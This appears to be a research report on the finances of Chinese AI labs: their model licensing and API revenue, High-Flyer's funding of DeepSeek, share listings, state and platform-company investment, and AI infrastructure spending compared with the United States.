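A developer can also publish a model's weights but charge large companies that sell access to it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026. The licence lets most companies use, modify and resell the model for free, but a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates had more than $20 million (134 million yuan) of revenue in any twelve months, according to Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter. Moonshot has reportedly asked for up to 30% of the revenue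 from K3 services on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, has disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement.

At 30%, licensing would pay better than running the model. Zhipu keeps about 25 yuan of every 100 that its API customers spend, after paying for computing, while Moonshot would receive 30 and need no chips. Covering one lab's bill would still require about 17 billion yuan ($2.5 billion) a year in sales by other companies, more than double Moonshot's current ARR.

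K3's size may help Moonshot enforce the licence, because few small companies can afford to run the model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) roughly estimates, from one Nvidia distributor's test, that renting the chips costs $17.7 (119 yuan) for a million tokens of input and a million of output. The most likely sellers are therefore large cloud companies, which are easier to find and have more to lose from a lawsuit.

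But a lawsuit might fail. American copyright generally requires a human author, and an automated process produces a model's weights, so courts may decide that nobody holds a copyright in them. It can also be hard to prove that a service runs on K3 or to find out how much the service earns. Companies that use the model only for their own work owe nothing.

Zhipu has made similar deals. Amazon added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to its cloud in October 2026 and will share the revenue, though neither side has published the percentage. AI Proem heard that Tencent's cloud business pays DeepSeek around a billion yuan for early access to its models. This is hard to believe, because it would be twice DeepSeek's total revenue for the first seven months of 2026.

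### Domestic and overseas sales

MiniMax provides the clearest split between domestic and foreign revenue. More than 70% of its revenue came from abroad in the first nine months of 2025, and 61% in the first half of 2026. Revenue in that half-year was about 476 million yuan ($71 million) abroad and 304 million yuan ($45 million) in mainland China. If gross margins were the same in both markets, Chinese customers provided 54 million yuan ($8 million) of gross profit, or about 2% of what a lab near the frontier spends in six months.

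Most of MiniMax's revenue came from abroad at the time, so the tiny margin on its apps reflects selling chatbots and video tools to consumers in general and is little evidence about consumers in China in particular.

Other Chinese apps depend on foreign customers too. ForkLog cites an estimate by Unique Research that 19 of the 23 highest-earning Chinese AI apps made most of their revenue overseas. The estimate may overstate the overseas share because it relies partly on traffic from the apps' websites to payment services such as Stripe, whereas Chinese customers mostly pay through Alipay or WeChat, often entirely on their phones.

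Zhipu built a strong base in China through custom projects, and it still sells to large customers there, many of them governments. Its move towards cloud sales makes it easier to serve developers anywhere. American companies are also using more Chinese models, but much of their money goes to whoever runs the model. Among American businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune.

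### Are Chinese customers unwilling to pay?

Even after recent price increases, most leading Chinese models cost between 0.3 and 3.4 yuan ($0.04 to $0.50) per task, according to Bianews, while the best Claude models cost about 13 to 27 yuan ($2 to $4). Huxiu argues that the difference comes from the customers. A software company or bank can use AI in its main work and will pay for quality, but a manufacturer or wholesaler may use it only to write reports and enter orders. China has more companies of the second kind, and its companies earn less. Chinese labs compete on price even though most of these companies can't use models from the labs' strongest rivals, which are American.

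LeadLeo adds that subscriptions are hard to sell because the mobile internet led Chinese users to expect free services, and because companies often approve software budgets one project at a time.

These arguments explain why Chinese customers might pay less, but competition between sellers can also lower prices. A customer willing to pay 10 yuan will pay 1 if another seller charges that. In 2024 DeepSeek set off a price war that cut API prices by 92%. Xiaomi and Tencent, neither of which relies on selling tokens for its income, made further cuts in 2026. Xiaomi announced cuts of up to 99% for its MiMo models in May, and Tencent followed in June with cuts of up to 97.5% for the DeepSeek models it runs.

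DeepSeek is the best evidence that a lab can charge low prices and still earn high margins. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business aims to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months. Zhou calculates that equipment that lasts five years and pays for itself every ten months brings in six times its cost, so if equipment were the only expense, five sixths of revenue, or 83%, would be gross profit. The Information reported an API margin of 82.9% for the first seven months of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates 70% to 80%. DeepSeek's overall margin was lower, about 45% in July, probably because it also runs a free chatbot for 130 million people.

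Liang also said that DeepSeek had no need to raise prices enough to maximise its revenue or profit. If he is right that it could charge more, its prices are weak evidence of the most its customers would pay. DeepSeek's margin is high, but its sales are too small for the profit to cover much of its spending. Even if all of its revenue for those seven months came from the API, its gross profit was about 394 million yuan ($59 million), while it spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on computing.

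Zhipu raised its prices in the first half of 2026 and still sold far more than before, which suggests that customers don't care only about price. A shortage of computing power has held back Chinese labs' sales. People in the industry told AI Proem that demand exceeded what the labs' chips could handle, and that some companies were limiting new users to keep their services running. Such a company's revenue would be low even if its customers were willing to pay.

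Because Zhipu and DeepSeek also sell to foreigners, ByteDance offers better evidence about the Chinese market. Its cloud business handled about half of the tokens that companies bought through public clouds in China in 2025. It earned only about 1.5 billion yuan ($221 million) from selling access to models that year, but by July 2026 annual recurring revenue from these sales was about 26.8 billion yuan ($4.0 billion). That figure may include some ordinary cloud computing, but Chinese businesses are evidently willing to pay for AI once it is useful enough to them. If ByteDance earned the same margin as Zhipu does on its API, its model sales would produce about 6.6 billion yuan ($984 million) of gross profit a year, enough to fund one lab near the frontier with a little left over.

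## How independent Chinese labs raised their money

The independent labs cover their losses with investors' money. In 2025 private investors put about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar) into the leading labs. In the first eight months of 2026 the labs raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) through listings and private rounds, according to Rhodium figures reported by Bianews. The jump is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 2025 figure presumably leaves out what the hedge fund High-Flyer spent on its own lab, DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the only one of these labs known to have received a large sum directly from narrow AI.

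### High-Flyer's trading profits

Liang Wenfeng founded High-Flyer in 2015 and DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer's models use prices, trading volumes and other data to predict which Chinese shares will do better than the rest over a short period. Its software buys those shares, sells those predicted to do worse, and repeats the process for a small gain each time. Wallstreetcn's *从梁文锋到王琛* (2026) says that leading funds of this kind replace their holdings up to about 20 times a year. A fund that replaces its holdings 15 times in a year and beats the market by 1% each time ends the year about 16% ahead.

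High-Flyer's system is narrow AI because it only predicts share prices, but the company does not sell AI. It earns fees for managing clients' money and gains from trading its own, partly at the expense of other investors in Chinese shares. Its success shows that narrow AI can earn enough in China to start a frontier lab, but is not evidence about the market for facial recognition or advertising.

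High-Flyer also gave DeepSeek a head start in chips. It spent nearly 200 million yuan ($30 million) on a computing cluster with about 1,100 graphics processors, which began operating in 2020, and then about 1 billion yuan ($149 million) on a second cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. High-Flyer bought these chips for its trading research, before the United States restricted A100 sales to China in 2022. When Liang turned to language models, he already had equipment that most new Chinese labs could no longer easily buy, and this part of the cross-subsidy does not appear in any funding round.

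High-Flyer publishes no accounts, so outsiders must estimate its profit from its funds' returns. Huxiu's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) reports an average return of 56.55% in 2025 and more than 70 billion yuan ($10 billion) under management. If the funds reached 70 billion yuan at the end of 2025 through returns alone, they would have gained about 25 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) during the year. At common industry rates of 1% of assets and 20% of gains, High-Flyer would have collected about 5.6 billion yuan ($840 million) in fees before its own costs, which is slightly more than a lab near the frontier needs for a year.

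The true figure could be much higher, because High-Flyer reportedly manages a lot of its own money and keeps all the gains on it. If half of the 70 billion yuan belonged to High-Flyer and its owners, their income would have been about 15 billion yuan ($2.3 billion). Wallstreetcn estimates the total under management at up to about 140 billion yuan ($21 billion) in July 2026, which may include money belonging to High-Flyer and related companies.

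Only part of this income came from using AI. According to Huxiu's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026), China's quantitative funds beat their benchmarks by an average of 16.75% in 2025, so a large part of High-Flyer's 56.55% return probably came from a rising market. Liang's funds also made a paper gain of about 924 million yuan ($138 million) in 2026 when newly listed shares in the memory-chip maker CXMT jumped on their first day, a kind of profit that doesn't require machine learning.

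Trading profits are also unreliable. CFi.CN's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026) reports that Chinese shares fell sharply in July 2026 and that all nine High-Flyer products in one data firm's survey lost more than 20% that month. Only one was still up for the year, by 0.04%. Funds usually charge a performance fee only on gains above their previous peak, and a fund that has lost 20% must gain 25% to recover. High-Flyer may therefore earn little from performance fees for some time.

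DeepSeek's costs had exceeded what High-Flyer earned even in a good year. DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on computing in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about 19 billion ($2.8 billion) a year. The generous estimate of High-Flyer's income in 2025 is 15 billion.

### DeepSeek's outside investors

Until 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had refused to raise outside money, plan a listing or push hard for sales. DeepSeek opened its first outside funding round in April and closed it in June, having raised about 51 billion yuan. Huxiu lists the investors.

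| DeepSeek's first round | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| Tencent | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| NetEase (games) and JD.com (retail), 3.0 each | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| IDG Capital and Monolith, 3.0 each | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang, 1.5 each | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| The national AI fund | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 51.0 | 7.6 |

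Lack of cash was only one reason for DeepSeek's funding round. A venture investor cited by Gu, Guan and colleagues in *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* said the company also wanted to offer its staff shares because competitors were going public. Share options are hard to value in a company with no outside investors. Once outsiders have paid a known price, a researcher can compare DeepSeek's offer with one from a listed rival such as Zhipu.

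Liang gave up very little control. Commercial investors received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years, while the national AI fund got votes and no such restriction (China Money Network, *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush*, 2026). Liang still held 81.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese company in August, counting indirect stakes, according to company filings traced by WireScreen (*Built and Owned*, 2026). These terms leave him free to pursue a long-term goal in AI over short-term gains, as Feng describes him doing (*DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, 2026).

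Reported values for DeepSeek after the round range from 338 billion to nearly 400 billion yuan. TechNews' *DeepSeek 首輪外部集資估值逾 3,500 億人民幣* (2026) derives a value of about 351 billion yuan ($52 billion) from a listed investor's filing. The national fund paid about 980 million yuan for a stake that WireScreen calculates as 0.28%, which implies a similar value of 350 billion.

Nobody has published where Liang's 20 billion yuan came from. High-Flyer is his only other publicly known large business, and DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* attributes his strong position to High-Flyer's cash flow. Most of the money is probably trading profit, but the sum exceeds estimates of High-Flyer's 2025 income, so Liang must have saved it over several years, borrowed some of it or sold other investments.

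The second round relied much more on outside investors. A leak of Liang's comments to investors had interrupted the talks, but DeepSeek restarted them in August, aiming to raise 50 billion yuan. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026) names Monolith, Shixiang and CATL as returning investors and says that state investment bodies from Hefei were in the discussions. DeepSeek planned to use the money to help pay for about 1 gigawatt of additional computing capacity. By October it had raised $15 billion (about 100 billion yuan), nearly double its target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

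The two rounds raised a total of about 151 billion yuan ($23 billion). If Liang put nothing into the second, his own money made up 13% of the total.

That sum would keep a lab near the frontier running for 30 years at 5 billion yuan a year, but Liang hoped to spend it within half a year, if possible, according to notes of an investor meeting cited by Huxiu. Even so, Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, quotes him as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models". For DeepSeek, competing now costs far more than 5 billion yuan a year.

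DeepSeek plans to list on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market. China Money Network reported that it had chosen CITIC Securities to handle the listing and was about to appoint its first finance chief in September. TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* says the company aimed to finish its accounts by the end of 2026 and file soon afterwards. The shares could begin trading in early 2027. A prospectus would probably show for the first time how much High-Flyer spent on the lab before 2026.

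### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026. Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.20 each and raised about 4 billion yuan ($0.6 billion). MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165 each and raised about 4.1 billion yuan ($0.6 billion). At those prices, each company was worth roughly 44 billion yuan ($6.5 billion).

Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices then diverged. Gu and colleagues report that investors at first preferred MiniMax because of its overseas revenue, but switched to Zhipu as coding tools became popular. Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax had copied its models' outputs also hurt confidence in MiniMax. By late August Zhipu was worth about 449 billion yuan ($67 billion), ten times its value at listing, even though its shares had lost nearly half their value since June. MiniMax was worth about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), just over twice its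 value at listing.

A lab gets money from a higher share price only when it sells more shares. In July, MiniMax raised HK$16 billion (13.8 billion yuan, or $2.1 billion) from new shares and bonds that can convert into shares. That would pay for almost five years of research at the rate it spent in the twelve months to June 2026. Zhipu plans to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) on the STAR Market, almost four times what it raised in Hong Kong.

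Moonshot is still private, but the listings of Zhipu and MiniMax gave investors a price to compare it with.

| Moonshot's valuation | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27 | 4 |
| Late February 2026 | 54 | 8 |
| May 2026, in a round then under way | 134 | 20 |
| July 2026 | more than 201 | more than 30 |
| August 2026 | 335 | 50 |

Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion (50 billion yuan) in the first eight months of 2026, according to Huxiu, and was preparing to list in Hong Kong. Gu and colleagues report that Moonshot finished a funding round in late February and immediately opened another at about twice the price. One of the company's investors told them that many AI companies were running three rounds at once, with valuations that differed by as much as threefold.

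These valuations are high relative to the labs' revenue. Bianews puts Moonshot's value at about 50 times its annual recurring revenue, Zhipu's at 46 times and DeepSeek's at 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. At Anthropic's multiple, Moonshot would be worth about $21 billion (141 billion yuan) and would have to sell more than twice as large a stake to raise the same amount. The UBS analyst Xiong Wei told Gu and colleagues that scarcity had pushed up Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices, since few developers of general models are listed anywhere and few of the two companies' shares were available to trade. Listings by DeepSeek and Moonshot would reduce that scarcity.

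Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, estimates that Chinese labs have access to about a tenth of the funds available to American labs, and expects the Chinese labs to turn to stock market listings and private loans. Loans would suit them badly for now, because lenders expect regular interest and the labs lose money.

### The platform companies' stakes

Companies can also put their profits from narrow AI into a lab by investing in it. WireScreen traced the owners of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, and found that Tencent had invested in all five and Alibaba in three. Both companies build their own models, and these stakes let them profit if a rival succeeds. The investments may also bring their cloud businesses large customers.

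Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder in MiniMax, with 12.6%. WireScreen notes that reports of its stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%. These percentages don't measure how much money each lab received. Alibaba's MiniMax stake was worth about 12.7 billion yuan ($1.9 billion) in August, but most of that probably reflects the rise in MiniMax's value since Alibaba invested. And when an investor buys shares from an earlier shareholder, the lab receives nothing.

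Little of the platforms' money can be traced to narrow AI either. Advertising produces about a fifth of Tencent's gross profit, and narrow AI might account for 10% to 50% of that. Applying these shares to the 10 billion yuan Tencent put into DeepSeek gives 0.2 billion to 1.0 billion yuan ($30 million to $149 million) from narrow AI. The rest came mainly from games, payments, cloud computing and other services. The calculation is crude, since a company does not spend its income in fixed proportions. ByteDance's money would be better evidence that narrow AI pays for frontier models, but WireScreen does not list ByteDance among the repeat investors in the five labs.

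This source of funds may also become less reliable now that Alibaba and Tencent spend more cash than they take in (*China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, 2026).

### Cloud credits

A cloud company can pay for part of its stake in a lab with computing. Alibaba invested about $800 million (5.4 billion yuan) in Moonshot in early 2024, reportedly much of it in credits that Moonshot could spend only on Alibaba's cloud.

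Suppose a platform announces an investment of 1 billion yuan ($149 million), with 400 million in cash and 600 million in cloud credits. If its cloud business has a gross margin of 25%, supplying the computing costs it 450 million, so the whole investment costs it 850 million ($127 million), or less if the servers would otherwise have stood idle. The platform may also count the credits as cloud revenue when the lab spends them.

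Cloud credits are less flexible than cash because a lab cannot use them to pay researchers or buy computing from a cheaper supplier. If another cloud would provide the same computing for 480 million yuan, 600 million yuan in credits saves the lab only 480 million. But when chips are scarce, credits that guarantee access to them may be worth more than the same amount of cash.

Credits can still be a cross-subsidy, since the platform may have bought the chips with profit from its older businesses. But funding totals usually count credits at face value, so they can overstate both what the platform gave up and how much the lab could spend freely.

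### State money

Government money is often hard to see in a list of shareholders. Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced the investment funds on that list to their own investors and found eighteen government bodies with a combined indirect stake of 18.1%. The calculation multiplies the stakes along each chain of ownership. If a fund owns 10% of a company and a city owns 30% of the fund, the city's share of the company is 3%.

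The national pension fund has the largest of these stakes, at 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau at 2.7%. A pension fund invests to earn a return, and the managers of the intermediary funds may have chosen Moonshot without any instruction from the state. The state's 18.1% share is therefore better evidence of where some of the money came from than of government control. That figure also covers only Moonshot's Beijing company. Companies like Moonshot usually have a parent registered abroad, where foreign venture funds hold their shares, so the state's share of the group may be smaller.

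The state's role is easier to see at Zhipu and StepFun. Government bodies own 4.9% of Zhipu, and Tsinghua University, where Zhipu began, owns another 3.5%. Shanghai state investors and the insurer China Life joined StepFun's round in January 2026. StepFun then sought nearly $2.5 billion (17 billion yuan) more, and the expected investors included a Hong Kong government investment company and several electronics manufacturers.

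State money will probably become more common in the labs' private rounds, because other sources have shrunk. Dollar funds raised nearly 14% of Chinese venture capital in 2021 but barely 1% by early 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Gu and colleagues report that new money comes mainly from state-backed investors in yuan funds. A private venture firm's investment in a lab may therefore be partly state money.

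### Where each lab's money came from

DeepSeek's two funding rounds, Moonshot's fundraising and the share sales of Zhipu and MiniMax raised about 223 billion yuan ($33 billion) between January and October 2026. Liang's 20 billion yuan, about 9% of that, is the only large amount that probably came directly from narrow AI. Narrow AI's share was much higher before 2026, when High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work, including the R1 model that brought it close to the frontier.

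The table gives amounts in billions of yuan for 2026, with dollars in brackets. Investors' money goes in the "not separated" column if no breakdown is public. Own sales are revenue before costs.

| Lab | Narrow AI profit | Platform companies | State | Other investors | Investors not separated | Own sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | up to 20 ($3.0bn); amount before 2026 unknown | 16 ($2.4bn) | 1.0 ($0.1bn) | 14 ($2.1bn) | 100 ($15bn) | 0.5 ($0.07bn), January–July |
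| Moonshot | none known | unknown | unknown | unknown | 50 ($7.5bn) | unknown |
| Zhipu | none known | unknown | unknown | unknown | 4 ($0.6bn) | 1.0 ($0.14bn), January–June |
| MiniMax | none known | unknown | unknown | unknown | 18 ($2.7bn) | 0.8 ($0.12bn), January–June |
| StepFun | none known | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown; sought 17 ($2.5bn) | unknown |

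## Estimates for the whole sector: spending, cash flow and outside finance

The 179 billion yuan that leading labs raised in the first eight months of 2026 is small compared with the cost of China's AI data centres. In September Rhodium Group projected that Chinese companies would spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar) on AI infrastructure in 2026, double the 2025 figure and 15–20% of the American level. The largest listed platform companies could, as a group, fund their share from their own cash flow in 2025, but not in the first half of 2026.

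### What the 932 billion yuan covers

Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright surveyed 13 firms for the Rhodium study: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three state-owned phone companies, the labs Zhipu and MiniMax, and four companies that rent out data centres. The projection is based mainly on the spending plans of the large platform and phone companies. Rhodium expects spending to rise a further 39% in 2027, to about 1.3 trillion yuan ($193 billion).

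Rhodium's total almost certainly includes ByteDance, because Rhodium says that ByteDance's enlarged plan contributes more to the 2026 increase than any other company's. It is unclear how ByteDance is counted, since Rhodium describes its 13 firms as listed companies and ByteDance is neither listed nor among the 13. (Huawei is not listed either.)

The figures for 2026 and 2025 both support this. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan ($31 billion) in the first half of 2026. If they spent the same again in the second half, the other ten firms would need to spend 516 billion ($77 billion) to reach the total without any spending by ByteDance. Rhodium's growth rate implies a total of about 459 billion yuan ($69 billion) for 2025, which is close to the forecast of 490 billion ($73 billion) that China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) cites for a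 group of companies that included ByteDance.

ByteDance is also the least certain part of the total, since reports of its 2026 plans ranged from about 200 billion to 469 billion yuan. The difference is more than a quarter of Rhodium's estimate. Leased data centres add to the uncertainty. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) finds that the largest platform company leases a fifth of China's data-centre capacity. It also reports that the biggest tenant files no annual report with American regulators, which suggests that the tenant is ByteDance, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. A survey of listed firms would miss those landlords' spending.

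Other forecasters arrive at similar totals, though each counts a slightly different set of companies. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026) gives estimates from the credit-rating agency Moody's, and Lee gives estimates from the investment firm Capital Group.

| Capital expenditure, billion yuan | China, 2025 | China, 2026 | United States, 2026 | China as a share of the US |
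|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium | 459 ($69bn) | 932 ($139bn) | about 5,360 ($800bn) | 17% |
| Moody's | 436 ($65bn) | 938–1,106 ($140–165bn) | over 5,260 ($785bn) | 18–21% |
| Capital Group | 382 ($57bn) | 791 ($118bn) | 5,300 ($791bn) | 15% |

The forecasts differ more for later years. Moody's gives the same range for 2027 as for 2026, so it expects spending to level off, while Rhodium expects another large rise. The brokerage Bernstein is more optimistic than either, and forecasts that spending will grow from $81 billion (543 billion yuan) in 2025 to $547 billion (3.7 trillion yuan) in 2030, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Capex to Reach USD547 Billion by 2030*. That is growth of about 47% a year.

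The gap between China and the United States is smaller in data-centre capacity than in spending. The International Energy Agency put Chinese capacity at 28 gigawatts at the end of 2025, against 52 in the United States. Everlyn and her colleagues count over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States for the end of 2026. But these figures cover ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, and a gigawatt of older or weaker chips provides less computing power. Land and construction also cost less in China.

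### Why revenue covers less than 8% of the spending

Stan reports that revenue from Chinese AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's capital expenditure. The figure appears to be the ARR of China's AI models, about 72 billion yuan ($10.7 billion), divided by capital expenditure of 932 billion yuan, which gives 7.7%. Actual sales for 2026 could be lower, since ARR annualizes recent revenue.

The spending figure causes a bigger problem, because a company pays for a server up front and uses it for years. If all the equipment lasted five years, the 2026 purchases would cost 186 billion yuan ($28 billion) a year, and the same revenue would cover 38% of that. This does not mean the labs are close to breaking even, because they or their cloud suppliers also have to pay for electricity, staff and equipment bought in earlier years.

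Most of the equipment also has little to do with frontier research. It is used to run chatbots, serve cloud customers and select advertisements. At 5 billion yuan a year each, 932 billion yuan would pay for 186 labs near the frontier. In 2026 DeepSeek was spending about 19 billion yuan a year on computing, which is 2% of the total, and part of that went on answering users' questions. Even OpenAI's entire research budget for 2025 would be 14% of the total.

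The 8% leaves out advertising income. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), a commentary on the Rhodium study, points out that Tencent credits AI with improving its advertising business, but that this income does not appear in any chart of ARR. If a chip ranks videos in the morning and answers chatbot questions in the evening, the money it earns from ranking videos is not counted as AI revenue. So although the 8% is good evidence that model sales cannot pay for China's data centres, it is a poor guide to whether Chinese companies can afford frontier research.

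### Cash flow in China and the United States

The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) in 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan (−$2.4 billion) in the first half of 2026. Because the 2026 figure covers only six months, the table halves the 2025 amounts. The table also shows the effect of Tencent's prepayments for computing, which were about 51 billion yuan ($7.7 billion) in the second quarter.

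| Free cash flow, billion yuan | Average half-year, 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 85 ($13bn) | −16 (−$2.4bn) |
| The same, without Tencent's second-quarter prepayments | 85 ($13bn) | 35 ($5.2bn) |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | 640 ($96bn) | 94 ($14bn) |

Excluding the prepayments, the Chinese companies' cash flow fell by 59%, less than the 85% fall at the American companies. Tencent recorded these payments under operations rather than as capex, so its capex alone understates its AI spending.

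The third quarter was much worse. The three Chinese companies had a combined free cash flow of minus 108 billion yuan (−$16 billion), which brought the nine-month total to minus 124 billion yuan (−$19 billion). Tencent's prepayments in the second and third quarters came to about 137 billion yuan ($21 billion). Without them, the three companies' combined free cash flow for the nine months would have been about 13 billion yuan ($2 billion). But Tencent may need to buy more computing once it has used what it paid for, so excluding the prepayments entirely makes its finances look too strong.

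The combined figures also hide a difference between the companies. Tencent alone had roughly 180 billion yuan of free cash flow in 2025, so Alibaba and Baidu together were already spending more than they took in. The change in 2026 is largely due to Tencent, which also began spending more than it took in.

American companies face a similar squeeze at a far larger scale. Capex already took 71% of their operating cash flow in 2025, compared with 50% at large Chinese cloud companies, according to UBS estimates reported in Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check*. But the American companies have more profitable cloud businesses and can borrow more easily. In the first half of 2026, the five in the table borrowed $163 billion (1.1 trillion yuan) more than they repaid, mostly by selling long-term bonds. That is more than Rhodium expects all the Chinese companies to spend on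 AI infrastructure in the whole year.

The large Chinese cloud companies also depend heavily on domestic consumption for their cash. According to Huxiu, Rhodium found that 57% of their 2025 revenue was tied to it, through e-commerce, entertainment and advertising.

### Who lends and who invests

Large Chinese companies fill the gap mainly with bank loans and share sales, and have so far made little use of bonds. According to Rhodium, as reported by Huxiu, this is because banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors and readily accept data centres as collateral. Loans are also cheap. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while the large American cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. On a loan of 100 billion yuan, the difference saves 1.6 billion yuan a year ($239 million), or about a third of what a lab near the frontier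 costs.

Independent labs cannot borrow on this scale because they have little collateral. State-owned banks have begun to offer "token loans" based on a company's computing power and use of AI models. But Caixin Global's *Chinese Banks Launch Token Loans to Fund AI Firms* (2026) says these are typically only several million yuan per borrower. A loan of 5 million yuan ($750,000) would cover the costs of a lab near the frontier for about nine hours.

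Chinese banks had lent 3.27 trillion yuan ($488 billion) to small and medium-sized technology companies by the end of 2024. That is 3.5 times Rhodium's figure for AI spending in 2026, but the loans went to technology companies of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models.

So the labs depend on selling shares, and the market for those shares has become much less favourable. Stan reports that the STAR 50, an index of companies on the Shanghai market where DeepSeek plans to list, fell 43% between late July and November 2026. Better results may not reverse the fall. One fund manager said that "strong numbers no longer work for tech" after profits at listed Chinese companies had risen by about a quarter, according to The Next Web's *Chinese profits rose 25.7%. The CSI 300 fell 9%*.

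Some private investors in China are also less patient than they appear. ChinaTalk reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a listing date. The founder is personally liable in about two thirds of cases. Such a contract is close to a loan, and it gives the start-up a strong reason to list before its research can make money.

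Private investors put $12.4 billion (83 billion yuan) into Chinese AI companies in 2025 and $285.9 billion (1.9 trillion yuan) into American ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The Chinese figure is probably too low because it misses much of the money from state funds, but the gap is too large for state money to close easily. Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $80 billion (536 billion yuan) in a single listing in November 2026, about three times what the leading Chinese labs had raised in the first eight months of that year.

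Smaller data-centre companies often rely on leasing. In one common arrangement, a company sells its chips to a leasing firm for cash and then pays rent to keep using them. According to figures from a state research academy, cited by Huxiu, 54.3% of new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026 involved some kind of lease finance. A Sichuan company that had bought chips this way went bankrupt, and 15 leasing firms lost money. Leasing is risky for lenders because nobody can be sure what a used AI chip will be worth in three years.

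### Why state money goes to chips

Since 2023, government funds have supplied 47% of equity investment in Chinese AI chips and servers, and banks, mostly state-owned, have supplied another 14%, according to Rhodium's figures in Huxiu. Private investors supply most of the money for models and applications. The national funds also favor chips. China's main chip fund has had three rounds of capital since 2014, totaling 687 billion yuan ($102 billion), while the national AI fund set up in 2025 has 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) for everything from computing to robots.

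Chip factories and data centres suit public investors because their machines and buildings can serve as collateral and be included in local statistics. Much of a lab's value lies in a few hundred researchers, who can leave. ChinaTalk adds that local officials change posts every three to five years and want results they can show before their next review. American export controls also give the state a strategic reason to favour chips, since China can't be sure of buying them abroad but can already train near-frontier models. Rhodium expects the state to keep favouring chips even if it invests more aggressively.

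Labs still benefit from this money if it leads to cheaper or more plentiful Chinese chips. Some also get state money directly. China Daily reports that Moonshot's new shareholders include a Beijing government AI fund, a state-backed Shanghai fund and China Mobile. It also reported that the national chip fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, but the fund was not among the investors named when the round closed.

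The state may soon pay for far more computing. Lee says officials were considering a national network of AI data centres costing around 2 trillion yuan ($299 billion) over five years. That is about 400 billion yuan a year, or 43% of Rhodium's estimate for all AI infrastructure spending in 2026. Lee objects that state money cannot make customers pay for AI services, so some of the data centres could stand half empty. ChinaTalk reports that many centres built since 2023 already lie idle or run at 20–30% of capacity, but Everlyn and her colleagues, who tracked more than 1,000 sites, call the belief that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption.

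### Do government funds choose well?

The best evidence on how well the state picks AI companies comes from four economists, three of whom also worked on the studies of police contracts. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, describes how they tracked the investments of 1,863 government venture funds between 2000 and 2023. These funds often invest through other funds, so the economists traced the money through those funds and linked more than 90% of it to particular companies. They then compared the AI companies that government funds chose with those that private funds chose. Government funds invested $912 billion (6.1 trillion yuan) over a decade, 23% of it in AI-related firms.

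Government funds tended to choose companies that had produced less software than the ones private funds chose. Those companies then grew faster, and their software output rose by 500% by 2023. But fast growth is easier from a low starting point. For example, a state-backed company that went from 2 programs to 12 would have grown by 500%, while a privately backed company that went from 10 to 40 would have grown by only 300% and still be well ahead. The economists found that the state-backed companies likewise grew faster but did not overtake the others in total output.

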